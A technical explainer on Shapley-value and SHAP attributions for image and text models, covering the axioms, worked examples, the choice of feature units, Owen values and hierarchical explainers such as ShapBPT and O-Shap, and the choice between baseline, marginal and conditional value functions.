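# Shapley-value attributions for image and text models

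## Shapley values for a single prediction

A Shapley-value attribution divides one output of a machine-learning model among the parts of its input. These parts may be pixels or larger regions for an image classifier, or words for a text classifier. Software usually draws the result as a heatmap, with one colour for parts that raised the score and another for parts that lowered it. The formula comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can gain together. Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gain among its members. The best-known software for applying it to models is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

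### The question an attribution answers

An attribution splits a single prediction into contributions, with one number for each part of the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from interpretability in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, where interpretability concerns how far a person can predict or audit a model from its structure alone.

Linear models show the difference between explaining a model and explaining one prediction. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that each coefficient describes the model as a whole. Multiplying the coefficient by the feature's value gives that feature's contribution to one prediction. This contribution is implicitly relative to an input where the feature equals zero. Shapley values also depend on a comparison, because they divide up the difference between the model's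 output on the full input and its output when every part is absent.

Removing one part of an input at a time and measuring the change in output gives misleading shares when parts overlap. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this with the expression "1 OR 1". If either 1 is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so neither input gets credit, although together they determine the result. Their remedy is to consider every subset of the inputs. With both values hidden, the result is 1 with probability 3/4, because three of the four possible pairs give 1. Revealing both values raises this probability by 1/4, which the inputs share equally, so each gets 1/8.

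### The formula

A *player* is a unit of the input that receives credit. A *coalition* is a set S of players that stay visible to the model while the rest are absent. The *value function* v maps each coalition S to v(S), the model's output when only the players in S are visible. If player i is not in S, its *marginal contribution* to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in output when i joins.

The Shapley value of i is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to all the coalitions that lack it. With n players in the full set N:

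$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The weights look arbitrary until one thinks about orders. Suppose the players join one at a time and all n! orders are equally likely. Exactly |S|!(n−|S|−1)! of those orders put the members of S ahead of i and everyone else behind it: arrange S, place i, arrange the rest. So the weight is the probability that S is already in place when i joins, and a plain average over orders gives the same value:

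$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

Here π runs over all orders of the players, and P is the set of players ahead of i in π. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value in these terms, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

There are 2ⁿ coalitions, so for more than about twenty players, tools such as KernelSHAP estimate the sum from a sample of them. Sampling affects the accuracy of the estimates but not the values themselves.

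### A worked example

In this example, a sentiment model scores the text "not bad film", with positive scores for praise and negative scores for complaint. The players are the three tokens, the word-like pieces into which a language model splits text. The eight coalitions have the following hypothetical scores.

| Visible tokens | v |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| bad | −4 |
| film | 0 |
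| not, bad | 2 |
| not, film | −1 |
| bad, film | −4 |
| not, bad, film | 2 |

Three tokens have six orders. Each row below gives the change in score as each token joins.

| Order | not | bad | film |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not, bad, film | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| not, film, bad | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| film, not, bad | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| bad, not, film | +6 | −4 | 0 |
| bad, film, not | +6 | −4 | 0 |
| film, bad, not | +6 | −4 | 0 |
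| **Average** | **2.5** | **−0.5** | **0** |

The subset form gives the same value for "not". The word's marginal contributions to the empty coalition, {bad}, {film} and {bad, film} are −1, 6, −1 and 6, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the weighted sum is 2.5.

A value of −0.5 may look mild for a word that scores −4 alone. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's derivation of the Shapley value makes the reason easy to see. They first break v into interactions, where a group's interaction is its value minus the sum of its smaller subsets' interactions. They then share each interaction equally among the group's members. In this game, "not" is worth −1 alone and "bad" is worth −4. Together they are worth 2, which is 7 more than their sum of −5, so each word gets 3.5 from the interaction. "Not" therefore ends at −1 + 3.5 = 2.5 and "bad" at −4 + 3.5 = −0.5. The final list of three numbers omits the interaction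 of 7, which contains most of what a reader would want to know about "not bad".

### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Shapley values satisfy four conditions, which game theorists call axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v of all the players minus v of the empty coalition.
- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, their values are equal.
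- Null player: a player that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of their values.

The token values in the example sum to 2.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 2, the score of the full text, so efficiency holds. The token "film" adds nothing to any coalition of the other tokens, so its value is zero, as the null player axiom requires. Linearity means that if we average the scores of two sentiment models, each token's value for the average is the average of its values for the two models.

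Shapley proved that the formula above is the only rule that satisfies these axioms for every game. (The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists three axioms from the 1953 paper, which combined efficiency and the null player condition into one.) Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof. It uses games that have value 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group are null, so they get zero. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they get equal shares of the 1. Every game is a weighted sum of such games in exactly one way, so linearity fixes all the values. The "not bad film" game is the weighted sum of the games for {not}, {bad} and {not, bad}, with weights −1, −4 and 7, which are the interactions from the worked example.

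The theorem concerns a rule that works across many games, and the axioms may not determine the values when applied to one game alone. For "not bad film", efficiency and the null player axiom fix "film" at 0 and require the other two values to sum to 2. Symmetry adds nothing, because "not" and "bad" are not interchangeable. Values of 1 and 1 would satisfy these three axioms, and so would 5 and −3. Linearity excludes both pairs because it ties this game to others. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that it is enough to apply the axioms to games built by adding and subtracting the original game's subgames, which are the same game with some players left out.

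The larger limitation is that the theorem takes v as given. The axioms apply to v, and the model matters only through how v is built from it. A "null player" is therefore a player that never changes v, which is not quite the same as an input the model ignores. Chen and colleagues note that under one common definition of absence, credit spreads to correlated features even if the model does not use all of them directly, and this violates none of the axioms. People also dispute whether these are the right axioms for an explanation, an objection that would remain even if everyone agreed on v.

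### From Shapley to SHAP

Shapley was writing about economic games, and more than fifty years passed before researchers applied his idea to individual predictions. In a 2009 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko computed v by retraining the classifier on each subset of features. Their 2010 paper instead kept the original classifier and averaged its output over all possible values of the hidden features, treating every value as equally likely. They proved that the resulting contributions are Shapley values and proposed sampling to avoid evaluating every subset.

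Lundberg and Lee extended this work in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) and then in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which named the framework SHAP. In the 2017 paper, they observed that six existing methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a constant plus one number for each part that is present. Three of the six already used Shapley's equations. The others included LIME, which fits a small linear model to the outputs on perturbed copies of the input, and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a neural network.

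They then set out three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the attributions sum to the model's output. *Missingness* means that a part already absent from the input gets zero. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a part's marginal contributions rise or stay the same, its attribution does not fall. Only the Shapley values have all three. Their theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", which is the procedure that turns a coalition into an input the model can process. This leaves the same gap as before, because v has to be fixed first.

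SHAP defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the visible features. That expectation is hard to compute, so SHAP also allows an approximation that treats the features as independent. The two versions are different games when features depend on each other, and people have used the name SHAP for both.

### Three choices that define v

An image classifier takes a whole image as input and has no built-in output for part of one, which is why Chen and colleagues stress that machine-learning models are not coalitional games by default. To define the value function v, someone has to choose the units, the rule for removing them and the output to explain.

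**Units.** In the game above, every token is a player, as in shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, an example from a current software library. If "not bad" is one player instead, it gets 2, "film" gets 0, and the negative share for "bad" disappears.

The choice of removal rule can have a very large effect. In SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a demonstration from the library's documentation, a classifier gives the sentence "I like this movie." a positive-sentiment score of 5.16. Replacing both "like" and "this" with the model's mask token lowers the score to 0.60, while replacing the pair with an ellipsis lowers it only to 4.22. Adding the two words to the rest of the sentence therefore raises the score by 4.56 under the first rule and by 0.94 under the second.

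**Output explained.** Štrumbelj and Kononenko already had the user pick which class label to explain, such as "survived" or "died" for a Titanic passenger. The user must also choose between explaining log-odds and explaining probability, which is easier to overlook. A two-class classifier typically computes a logit, or log-odds, and passes it through the sigmoid function to get a probability. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so equal changes in log-odds produce unequal changes in probability.

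Suppose the scores in the "not bad film" game are log-odds. Scores of 0, −1, −4 and 2 then correspond to probabilities of 0.50, 0.27, 0.02 and 0.88. The Shapley values computed from these probabilities are about 0.316 for "not", 0.065 for "bad" and 0 for "film". The value for "bad" has changed from negative to positive, although the model, the input units and the removal rule are the same. When "bad" joins first, it lowers the probability by 0.48 (from 0.50 to 0.02), and when it joins after "not", it raises the probability by 0.61 (from 0.27 to 0.88). In log-odds, the loss was 4 and the gain only 3.

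A feature's Shapley value can depend on which form of the model's output is explained. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) explained the log-odds, probability and yes-or-no decision of a simple model with two independent, normally distributed features. The three sets of values can disagree about a feature's sign and about which feature matters most. In one case, both features are exactly at their averages and the model leans towards "yes". Both Shapley values are then zero for the log-odds but positive for the probability and the decision. Learning a feature's value narrows the range of scores the model might give. Because the sigmoid flattens near 1, a narrower range has a higher average probability, so even a feature at its average gets a positive value.

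The SHAP demonstration explains the same film reviews in probabilities and in log-odds. In one review, "Worth" has the largest absolute value in probabilities (+0.164, against −0.114 for "but"), while "but" has the largest in log-odds (−1.739, against +1.247 for "Worth"). The library also grouped some neighbouring tokens differently in the two runs, so scale may not account for the whole change. Its documentation recommends log-odds so that the values sum correctly to the output. That reason is mistaken, because efficiency holds for any v, and the probability values in the demonstration do sum to the difference between the two outputs.

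*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists five things that one has to state before an attribution for generated text has a fixed meaning. One of them is the score being explained, such as a logit, a probability or a log-likelihood. Two explanations of the same output can divide up different scores.

Even "log-odds" can be ambiguous when the removal rule averages over many replacements for the absent parts, because averaging the log-odds defines a different game from averaging the probabilities and then converting to log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives a case where the model's log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal chance. The first method gives 2 and the second gives 1.05.

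Which of these scales is appropriate depends on how the model's output is used. Kumar and Chandran mention a bank that estimates its default rate from a model's probabilities and accepts or rejects applicants based on the same model's decisions. Two heatmaps can be compared only if they are known to explain the same output.

Researchers often compare heatmaps using two tests that depend only on how each heatmap ranks the units. The *deletion test* removes units from the full input, highest-ranked first, and tracks how quickly the model's output falls. The *insertion test* adds the units to an empty input in the same order and tracks how quickly the output rises.

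## What counts as a feature: pixels, superpixels, patches and tokens

An attribution method needs a list of players before it can assign credit. For a photograph at the common classifier size of 224 by 224, the players could be 50,176 pixels, 196 square patches or a few dozen irregular regions. For a paragraph of text, they could be subword tokens, words or sentences.

Pixels give the most detailed map without anyone having to choose region boundaries, but their Shapley values are the hardest to estimate. An image with 50,176 pixels has 2^50,176 coalitions, a number with 15,105 digits, and adding or removing one pixel rarely changes a classifier's output noticeably. If the full image scores 10 points above the empty one, the average pixel's attribution is about 0.0002 points, which sampling error can easily exceed.

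Superpixels are connected regions of similar colour or texture. Thirty of them have about a billion coalitions, which is too many to run but few enough to sample well. Hiding one also removes something a person would notice, such as an ear or a stretch of sky. The drawback is that the image is segmented before the attributions are calculated. If the segmentation puts a dog's ear and the sofa behind it in one region, the two share a single attribution that no later calculation can split. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues point out in *ShapBPT* (2026) that LIME has this problem because it segments the image once and cannot refine a bad segmentation.

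A vision transformer cuts its input into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and processes each square as a token. A 224 by 224 image has 14 × 14 = 196 of these patches. Using them as players matches the units the model works with. But patch boundaries don't follow the content of the image, so one patch may contain an eye and part of a hedge. Convolutional networks also have no such units. A transformer with 32-pixel patches has only 49 players for the same image, so the attribution maps for two transformers may not match patch for patch.

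Subword tokens have much the same advantage and drawback. They are what a language model receives, but a tokeniser may split "unbelievable" into three pieces and leave "film" whole, and another model's tokeniser may split words differently. Using whole words lets a reader compare two models on the same units. Using sentences makes exact calculation practical, since a review of ten sentences has only 1,024 coalitions, and usually keeps a negation together with the word it negates. However, sentence-level attributions don't show which word in the sentence mattered.

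### Regrouping changes the answer

The Shapley values of the small units in a region generally do not add up to the value that the region would get as a single player.

Suppose a class score is 1 when at least two of three patches A, B and C are visible, and 0 otherwise. The patches are interchangeable, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3. If A and B are merged into one patch, the merged patch scores 1 by itself, and C adds nothing whether or not the merged patch is visible. The merged patch therefore gets 1 and C gets 0, although the separate values of A and B add up to only 2/3.

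Both answers give exact Shapley values that sum to 1. In the three-player game, C gets its third by completing a pair when exactly one of A and B is present, which cannot happen once A and B are merged.

Adding up the Shapley values of a region's small units gives the Shapley value of the whole region if no interaction involves several of those units together with something outside the region. This follows from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's derivation, in which the units in an interaction share it equally. If an interaction involves t units, k of them inside the region, those k units together receive k/t of it. Merging the region into one player leaves t − k + 1 players in the interaction, so the region receives 1/(t − k + 1). The two fractions are equal only if k = 1 or k = t.

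That condition holds for "not bad film", whose only interaction is between "not" and "bad", so merging those two words left their total unchanged. It fails for the three patches, where each pair has an interaction of 1 and the trio has an interaction of −2, so the total is 1. As separate players, A and B together receive two thirds of the −2, or −4/3. When merged into one player, they receive half of it, or −1, which accounts for the missing 1/3.

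When an interaction of this kind is positive, cutting a region more finely raises its total. Suppose a text scores 1 if two particular words are both complete, and 0 otherwise. With words as players, each word gets 1/2. If the tokeniser cuts the first word into three tokens and leaves the second whole, the score requires all four tokens and each gets 1/4. The first word's tokens now add up to 3/4, although the model uses the two words as before. The same arithmetic gives large objects higher totals in pixel maps. To measure what the dog in a photograph contributes, it is better to make the dog a player than to add up the pixels inside its outline.

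### Owen values for nested groups

The Owen value, proposed by Guillermo Owen in 1977, is a compromise that keeps the small units as players but restricts how they can join. The players are divided into groups, and when a player joins, every group other than its own is either entirely present or entirely absent. The Owen value therefore averages only over orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively.

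With A and B as a group in the patch game, four orders keep them together: ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA. A adds 0, 1, 1 and 0 in these orders, so it gets 1/2. B also gets 1/2, and C gets 0. The group's total is now 1, the same as A and B get when merged into one unit. A group's Owen values always add up to what the group would get as a single player.

The restriction also shortens the calculation. Rashid and colleagues give an example with six players in the teams {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. The Shapley value of player 1 depends on its marginal contributions to 32 coalitions. The Owen value depends on only eight, because players 3, 4 and 5 are either all included or all left out.

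However, the values now depend on the grouping. If B is grouped with C instead of A, the values become 0 for A and 1/2 each for B and C. The three patches are interchangeable in v but get different values, so the Owen value violates the symmetry axiom.

Rashid and colleagues call the Owen value an approximation of the Shapley value, but more computation would not close the gap between them. The Owen values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 are already exact, and C's Shapley value is still 1/3. Their appendix notes that the two values differ. Choosing the groups, like choosing the units, changes the quantity being computed.

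### The Partition explainer, step by step

SHAP's Partition explainer computes Owen values on a tree in which every region splits into two smaller ones. For images, SHAP builds the tree with axis-aligned cuts, first cutting the image in half across its longer side, then cutting each half, and so on down to single pixels.

Let T be a region, i a pixel in it, and Q the set of other regions that are already visible. The credit that i receives is

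$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits into } T_1 \ni i \text{ and } T_2\\[4pt] \dfrac{v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)}{|T|} & \text{if } T \text{ stays whole}\end{cases}$$

The first line averages over the cases where the sibling region T₂ is absent and where it is present. The second line divides a region's contribution equally among its pixels. Rashid and colleagues derive this recursive form in their appendix because they could not find it in earlier publications.

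On a hypothetical photograph, the explainer first calls the model on the empty image and on the full one, and gets 0 and 0.9. It then splits the image into left and right halves and makes two more calls, one on each half alone, which return 0.6 for the left and 0.1 for the right. So the left half adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if it comes second. Its value is the average, 0.7, and the right half gets the remaining 0.2.

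Next the explainer splits the left half into top and bottom, once with the right half absent and once with it present, which takes four model calls. Suppose the top quarter scores 0.5 alone and 0.8 with the right half, while the bottom quarter scores 0 alone and 0.1 with the right half. With the right half absent, the top quarter adds 0.5 or 0.6, depending on whether it comes before or after the bottom quarter. With the right half present, it adds 0.7 or 0.8. These four values average 0.65, and the same procedure gives the bottom quarter 0.05. The two quarters still sum to the left half's 0.7, since splitting a region redistributes the credit within it but never changes the total.

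The explainer keeps splitting regions until it reaches its limit on model calls. It then divides each remaining region's credit evenly among its pixels, so a flat block in the heatmap may only mean that the explainer stopped splitting there.

Rashid and colleagues describe a rule that always splits the region with the most credit next. Their pseudo-code instead ranks regions by their weight in the average, which amounts to working down the tree level by level. Splitting by credit concentrates the model calls on the regions that contribute most to the score, but it can leave a region whole if its strongly positive and strongly negative parts add up to nearly zero.

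Each further level of depth roughly quadruples the number of model calls, because there are twice as many regions and each has twice as many combinations of surroundings. Splitting everything to depth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 takes 2, 10, 42, 170 and 682 calls, or (2/3)(4^d − 1) at depth d. Rashid and colleagues prove this O(4^d) growth, although their printed solution mistakenly has d − 1 in the exponent. Reaching single pixels in a 224 by 224 image takes 16 levels and almost three billion calls. A budget of 1,000 calls is enough for five complete levels, which give 32 regions, or for following one branch down eight levels to a block of 14 by 14 pixels.

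SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer*, a demonstration on photographs, recommends 300 to 500 model calls. It includes a quick run with 100 calls and a finer one with 5,000, but the first fills hidden regions by inpainting and the second by blurring, so the two maps differ in removal rule as well as in detail. The notes on the quick run attribute the label "American egret" to the "bump" over the bird's neck, which is a lot to infer from 100 calls. A map made of blocks can show that the area around the neck raised the score, but not which feature of the neck did so.

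The text version runs the same recursion on a tree whose leaves are tokens. SHAP builds this tree with simple rules, joining the pieces of a split word first and then short neighbouring groups. Sentences are short enough for the explainer to reach the leaves. A balanced tree of 16 tokens takes about 170 calls, while exact Shapley values require 65,536 coalitions. But the tree affects the result. If a review lists three adjectives and any two of them are enough for a positive score, the pair that the tree joins first gets all the credit. The third adjective gets zero, which a reader could easily take to mean that the model ignores it.

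### ShapBPT: a tree that follows colour

An axis-aligned cut can split an object, and recovering its outline then takes many more cuts. ShapBPT (Rashid et al., AAAI 2026) uses the same recursion on a different tree.

The new tree is a binary partition tree, a structure that image-processing researchers had developed for describing pictures at several scales. The algorithm builds it from the bottom up. Every pixel starts as its own region, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions whose union has the lowest value of

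$$\text{(squared colour range)} \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

The colour term adds up the squared ranges of the red, green and blue values in the merged region. The area term keeps the tree roughly balanced, and the perimeter term discourages ragged shapes. After 50,175 merges, a 224 by 224 image is a single region. Building the tree requires no calls to the explained model. The idea is that neighbouring pixels of similar colour probably have similar attributions, so stopping early and dividing a region's credit evenly among its pixels should do little harm.

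Rashid and colleagues compared the colour tree with the axis-aligned tree and LIME, each at 100, 500 and 1,000 calls, and with several gradient-based methods. They ran seven tasks with roughly 270 to 620 images each. Three used ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet50 and two vision transformers as classifiers. The others involved an object detector, a facial-attribute classifier, an anomaly detector and an artificial linear model. Two of the four scores were the insertion and deletion tests. The other two used intersection over union, the area shared by the top-ranked pixels and a reference outline of the object, divided by the total area the two cover together. One took the best value at any cut-off for top-ranked pixels, and the other averaged over cut-offs.

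The results appear as charts, without a table of scores, so the size of the gaps is hard to state. ShapBPT ranks first overall and beats most of the other methods with 100 calls. The results are closer on the ResNet50 task, where the axis-aligned tree does slightly better than ShapBPT on insertion and worse on deletion. GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the gradients in a network's late layers, has similar overlap scores on that task. In a separate check on 100 images, removing the colour term from the merging rule lowered the best overlap by 24% and the average overlap by 13%, while removing the perimeter term lowered them by 4% and 3%.

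The overlap scores are somewhat suspect because a tree that follows colour edges will tend to produce object-shaped regions whatever the model responds to. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and score badly. Rashid and colleagues reply that the comparison is unbiased because every method faces the same conditions, but it is still biased if the score itself favours one of the methods.

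The test on an artificial model is better evidence. The model's output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so each object pixel is worth the same and each background pixel is worth zero. Because the pixels don't interact, any tree gives these values if the explainer follows it all the way down, so differences between trees at a given budget must be estimation error. ShapBPT scored better than the axis-aligned tree at each of the three budgets, and in a further test with budgets from 100 to 2,000, the axis-aligned tree needed far more calls to reach similar scores. So ShapBPT's colour tree does find outlines sooner. For a neural network, where interactions are common, the two trees define different quantities, so we can't tell from a better score how much of the gain comes from faster estimation.

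Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank four maps by how much each map helped them understand the model's prediction. The students had a technical background in machine learning but no deep knowledge of explanation methods. Each ranked the maps for four images (a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench) without knowing which method had produced which map.

| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
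| --- | --- | --- |
| ShapBPT, 1,000 calls | 51% | 1.79 |
| GradCAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME, 1,000 calls | 10% | 2.56 |
| Axis-aligned tree, 1,000 calls | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT's lead over the axis-aligned tree is statistically significant (p = 0.00008), but its leads over GradCAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) are not at the usual 0.05 threshold. The students said they liked the crisp, noise-free look of the ShapBPT maps, but the study did not test whether seeing the maps helped anyone predict the model's behaviour.

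### O-Shap and axioms for groups

In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) give a more theoretical reason for using groups, arguing that two of Shapley's axioms, symmetry and null player, are a bad fit for images.

In a convolutional network, a pixel's effect depends on its position and its neighbours, so hardly any two pixels seem alike enough for the symmetry axiom to apply. This limits the axiom's use but does not make it wrong.

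The null player axiom applies only to pixels that add nothing to any coalition. Zhou and colleagues use it on regions with redundant pixels, where hiding one pixel changes nothing as long as its neighbours remain. They conclude that the axiom gives every pixel roughly zero even though the region matters. This does not follow, because a redundant pixel adds something once enough of its neighbours are absent, and it gets credit for that, just as both inputs did in "1 OR 1". If no pixel in a region added anything to any coalition, adding them one at a time would never change the score, so the region as a whole would not matter either. The merging example is a better argument for groups, because a region's total arguably should not depend on how finely it is cut.

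Zhou and colleagues replace the two axioms with group versions. Group symmetry applies only to pixels in the same group, and group dummy gives zero to every pixel of a group that adds nothing as a whole. They state that the Owen value is the only rule that satisfies these two axioms together with efficiency and linearity. As written, the four conditions also allow other rules. If each group contains a single pixel, group symmetry imposes no constraint, and crediting each pixel with whatever it adds in one fixed order satisfies all four conditions. In the patch game, the order A, B, C would give all the credit to B. Owen's theorem also requires interchangeable groups to get equal totals.

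O-Shap also introduces a new way of building the tree. The tree is meant to have the "positive T-property", which means that if the model assigns a segment to a category, it also assigns the larger segment around it to that category. A rectangular grid doesn't guarantee this, because the model may classify a dog's face as a dog but not a larger rectangle that includes background. O-Shap starts with segments found by an edge detector, then merges adjacent ones that the model scores similarly when given each one alone. Unlike ShapBPT's tree, O-Shap's therefore depends on the model as well as the image.

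The proof that this tree has the T-property assumes that a merged segment scores about the average of its parts, but this need not hold for a network. In the patch game, for example, each patch scores 0 alone and any two together score 1. The proof also assumes that the merged segments have similar scores, which is hard to maintain when merging continues until the whole image is one segment.

On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, O-Shap has the best mean intersection over union (0.338, against 0.278 for ordinary SHAP), but it agrees less well than SHAP with bounding boxes (0.471 against 0.615). It took 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 3.7 for SHAP and 0.5 for h-SHAP, an earlier hierarchical method with axis-aligned splits. In Zhou and colleagues' measurements, SHAP's running time rose from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds as the number of pixels grew 64-fold, although they describe it as exponential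 in the number of pixels. Those runs must have been estimates, because exact pixel-level values would take 2^1,024 coalitions even for their smallest images.

These scores don't isolate the effect of the new tree, because ordinary SHAP differs from O-Shap in more than its segmentation. A direct test would compare O-Shap with Owen values computed on an axis-aligned tree or a tree built from standard superpixels. Zhou and colleagues make that comparison only by eye, using heatmaps for six images.

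## What a missing feature means: baseline, marginal and conditional values

After choosing the units, one must also choose what replaces the missing ones. In *From Abstract to Actionable*, Xu, Chau and Burden (2025) explained a model's price estimate for one house under two common rules for removing features. The floor area of 1,360 square feet lowered the estimate by $97,000 under one rule and by $316,000 under the other.

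### Three value functions

Let x be the input to explain, x_S its visible part and S̄ the players outside S. The *baseline value function* takes the missing values from one fixed reference input x′, such as a grey image:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\; x'_{\bar S})$$

The *marginal value function* takes them from a random example in the data, runs the model, and averages over many such examples:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\; X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

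The *conditional value function* also averages over replacements, but it draws them from their distribution given the visible part:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\; X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Suppose the visible half of a photograph shows a beach. The marginal function fills the hidden half with the corresponding half of any photograph in the collection, perhaps one showing a kitchen. The conditional function fills it only with content that appears next to such a beach.

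The marginal function is the average of baseline functions, one for each example in the data, so by linearity the marginal Shapley values are averages of baseline Shapley values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proves that the marginal and conditional functions are equal when the features are statistically independent, because the visible features then give no information about the missing ones. Images and text don't meet this condition, since neighbouring parts of an image or a sentence are strongly dependent.

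Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function, but their independence assumption turns it into the marginal one. KernelSHAP therefore estimates the marginal function, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Running it for longer does not remove the difference between the two functions. Lundberg and Lee also offered a further simplification for linear models, which replaces the missing features with their averages and so gives a baseline function with the average input as x′.

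Some methods use a variant of the marginal function that draws each missing feature separately. This ignores any dependence between those features and can change the Shapley values. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model multiplies two features that are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Its average output is 1/2 if the features come from the same data point and 1/4 if they come from separate ones. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, so the Shapley values sum to 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

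A single baseline takes less computation, since each coalition needs only one model call, but it can be arbitrary. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues explain a linear model that includes gender, using a baseline of zeros. If men are coded as 0, a man's gender gets a value of 0 because it matches the baseline. If men are coded as 1, it gets −10, although the model makes the same predictions. If the baseline is the average, the coding makes no difference, but the reference person is part male and part female.

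### A copied feature

Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both are +1 or −1 with equal probability, so their mean is 0. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the Shapley values of the two features must sum to 1.

| Visible features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
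| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of x₁ and x₂** | **1 and 0** | **1/2 and 1/2** |

The two functions differ only when x₂ is visible alone. The marginal function then draws x₁ at random, and its values of +1 and −1 average to 0. The conditional function gives 1, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. Under the conditional function, whichever feature joins first raises v from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so they share the credit equally.

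Baseline values depend on the choice of baseline. With (−1, −1) as the baseline, x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 0. With (1, 1), both get 0 because the input equals the baseline. Averaging over these two baselines gives the marginal values, 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

An image classifier might detect whether a person is awake from the left eye alone. In every photograph in the data, the eyes are either both open or both closed. A marginal heatmap highlights only the left eye, while a conditional heatmap highlights both eyes equally. Both heatmaps are correct: covering the right eye would not change the score, and a person who saw only the right eye could still predict the score.

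A second classifier reads only the right eye, and a third averages the two eyes. All three classifiers agree on every photograph in the data, so their conditional values are the same, 1/2 for each eye. Their marginal values for the left and right eyes are 1 and 0 for the first classifier, 0 and 1 for the second, and 1/2 and 1/2 for the third. Marginal values therefore show which eye a classifier reads, but computing them requires running it on faces with one eye open and one closed, which never occur in the data.

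### Should an unused input get zero?

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness theorem means little for explanations, because one model has many value functions v and each has its own Shapley values. They want the axioms to apply to the model rather than to v. Their *Dummy* axiom requires a value of zero for any input that never affects the model's output. Baseline and marginal values satisfy this axiom, but conditional values violate it by giving x₂ a nonzero value even though the model ignores it. Shapley's null player axiom still holds because x₂ changes the conditional v.

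They worry that an auditor may find credit on a sensitive feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but all seven got nonzero conditional values.

Part of the problem in that experiment came from how the conditional averages were estimated rather than how they were defined. Sundararajan and Najmi computed each average from patients who matched on the visible features. When measurements are continuous, the only match may be the patient being explained. The value function then equals the full prediction once any feature is visible, so every feature gets an equal share regardless of the model. A tiny amount of noise in the data gave all ten features identical values. Including near matches reduces the problem, but the results then depend on how near a match has to be.

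They also report that conditional values violate linearity. In their example, y gets 22.5 for the model y² and 0 for the model x, but 13.25 for the model y² + x. The values don't add up because the first two games have only one player each, while the last has two. If x and y are players in all three games, y gets 11.25, 2 and 13.25, and the first two values sum to the third.

Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness theorem for their preferred method, baseline Shapley values, using axioms about the model: Dummy, linearity, symmetry and two conditions on how values respond to rescaling a feature and to increasing it. The theorem takes the baseline as given, so someone still has to choose it, which they regard as useful. For example, to explain a refused loan, one can pick a baseline that matches the applicant's age, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant could change.

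Xu and colleagues develop the same idea with a real example as the baseline. They compare a house with a similar one, as an estate agent would, and divide the difference in predicted price among the features that differ, so features with equal values get zero. Swapping the two houses reverses the sign of every attribution. The reader at least knows what the house is being compared with, which is unclear when the baseline is an average over thousands of houses.

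In an appendix, Sundararajan and Najmi also correct the theorem in the 2017 SHAP paper. Local accuracy, missingness and consistency determine the Shapley values uniquely only if symmetry is also assumed, because crediting each feature with what it adds in one fixed order satisfies the same three properties.

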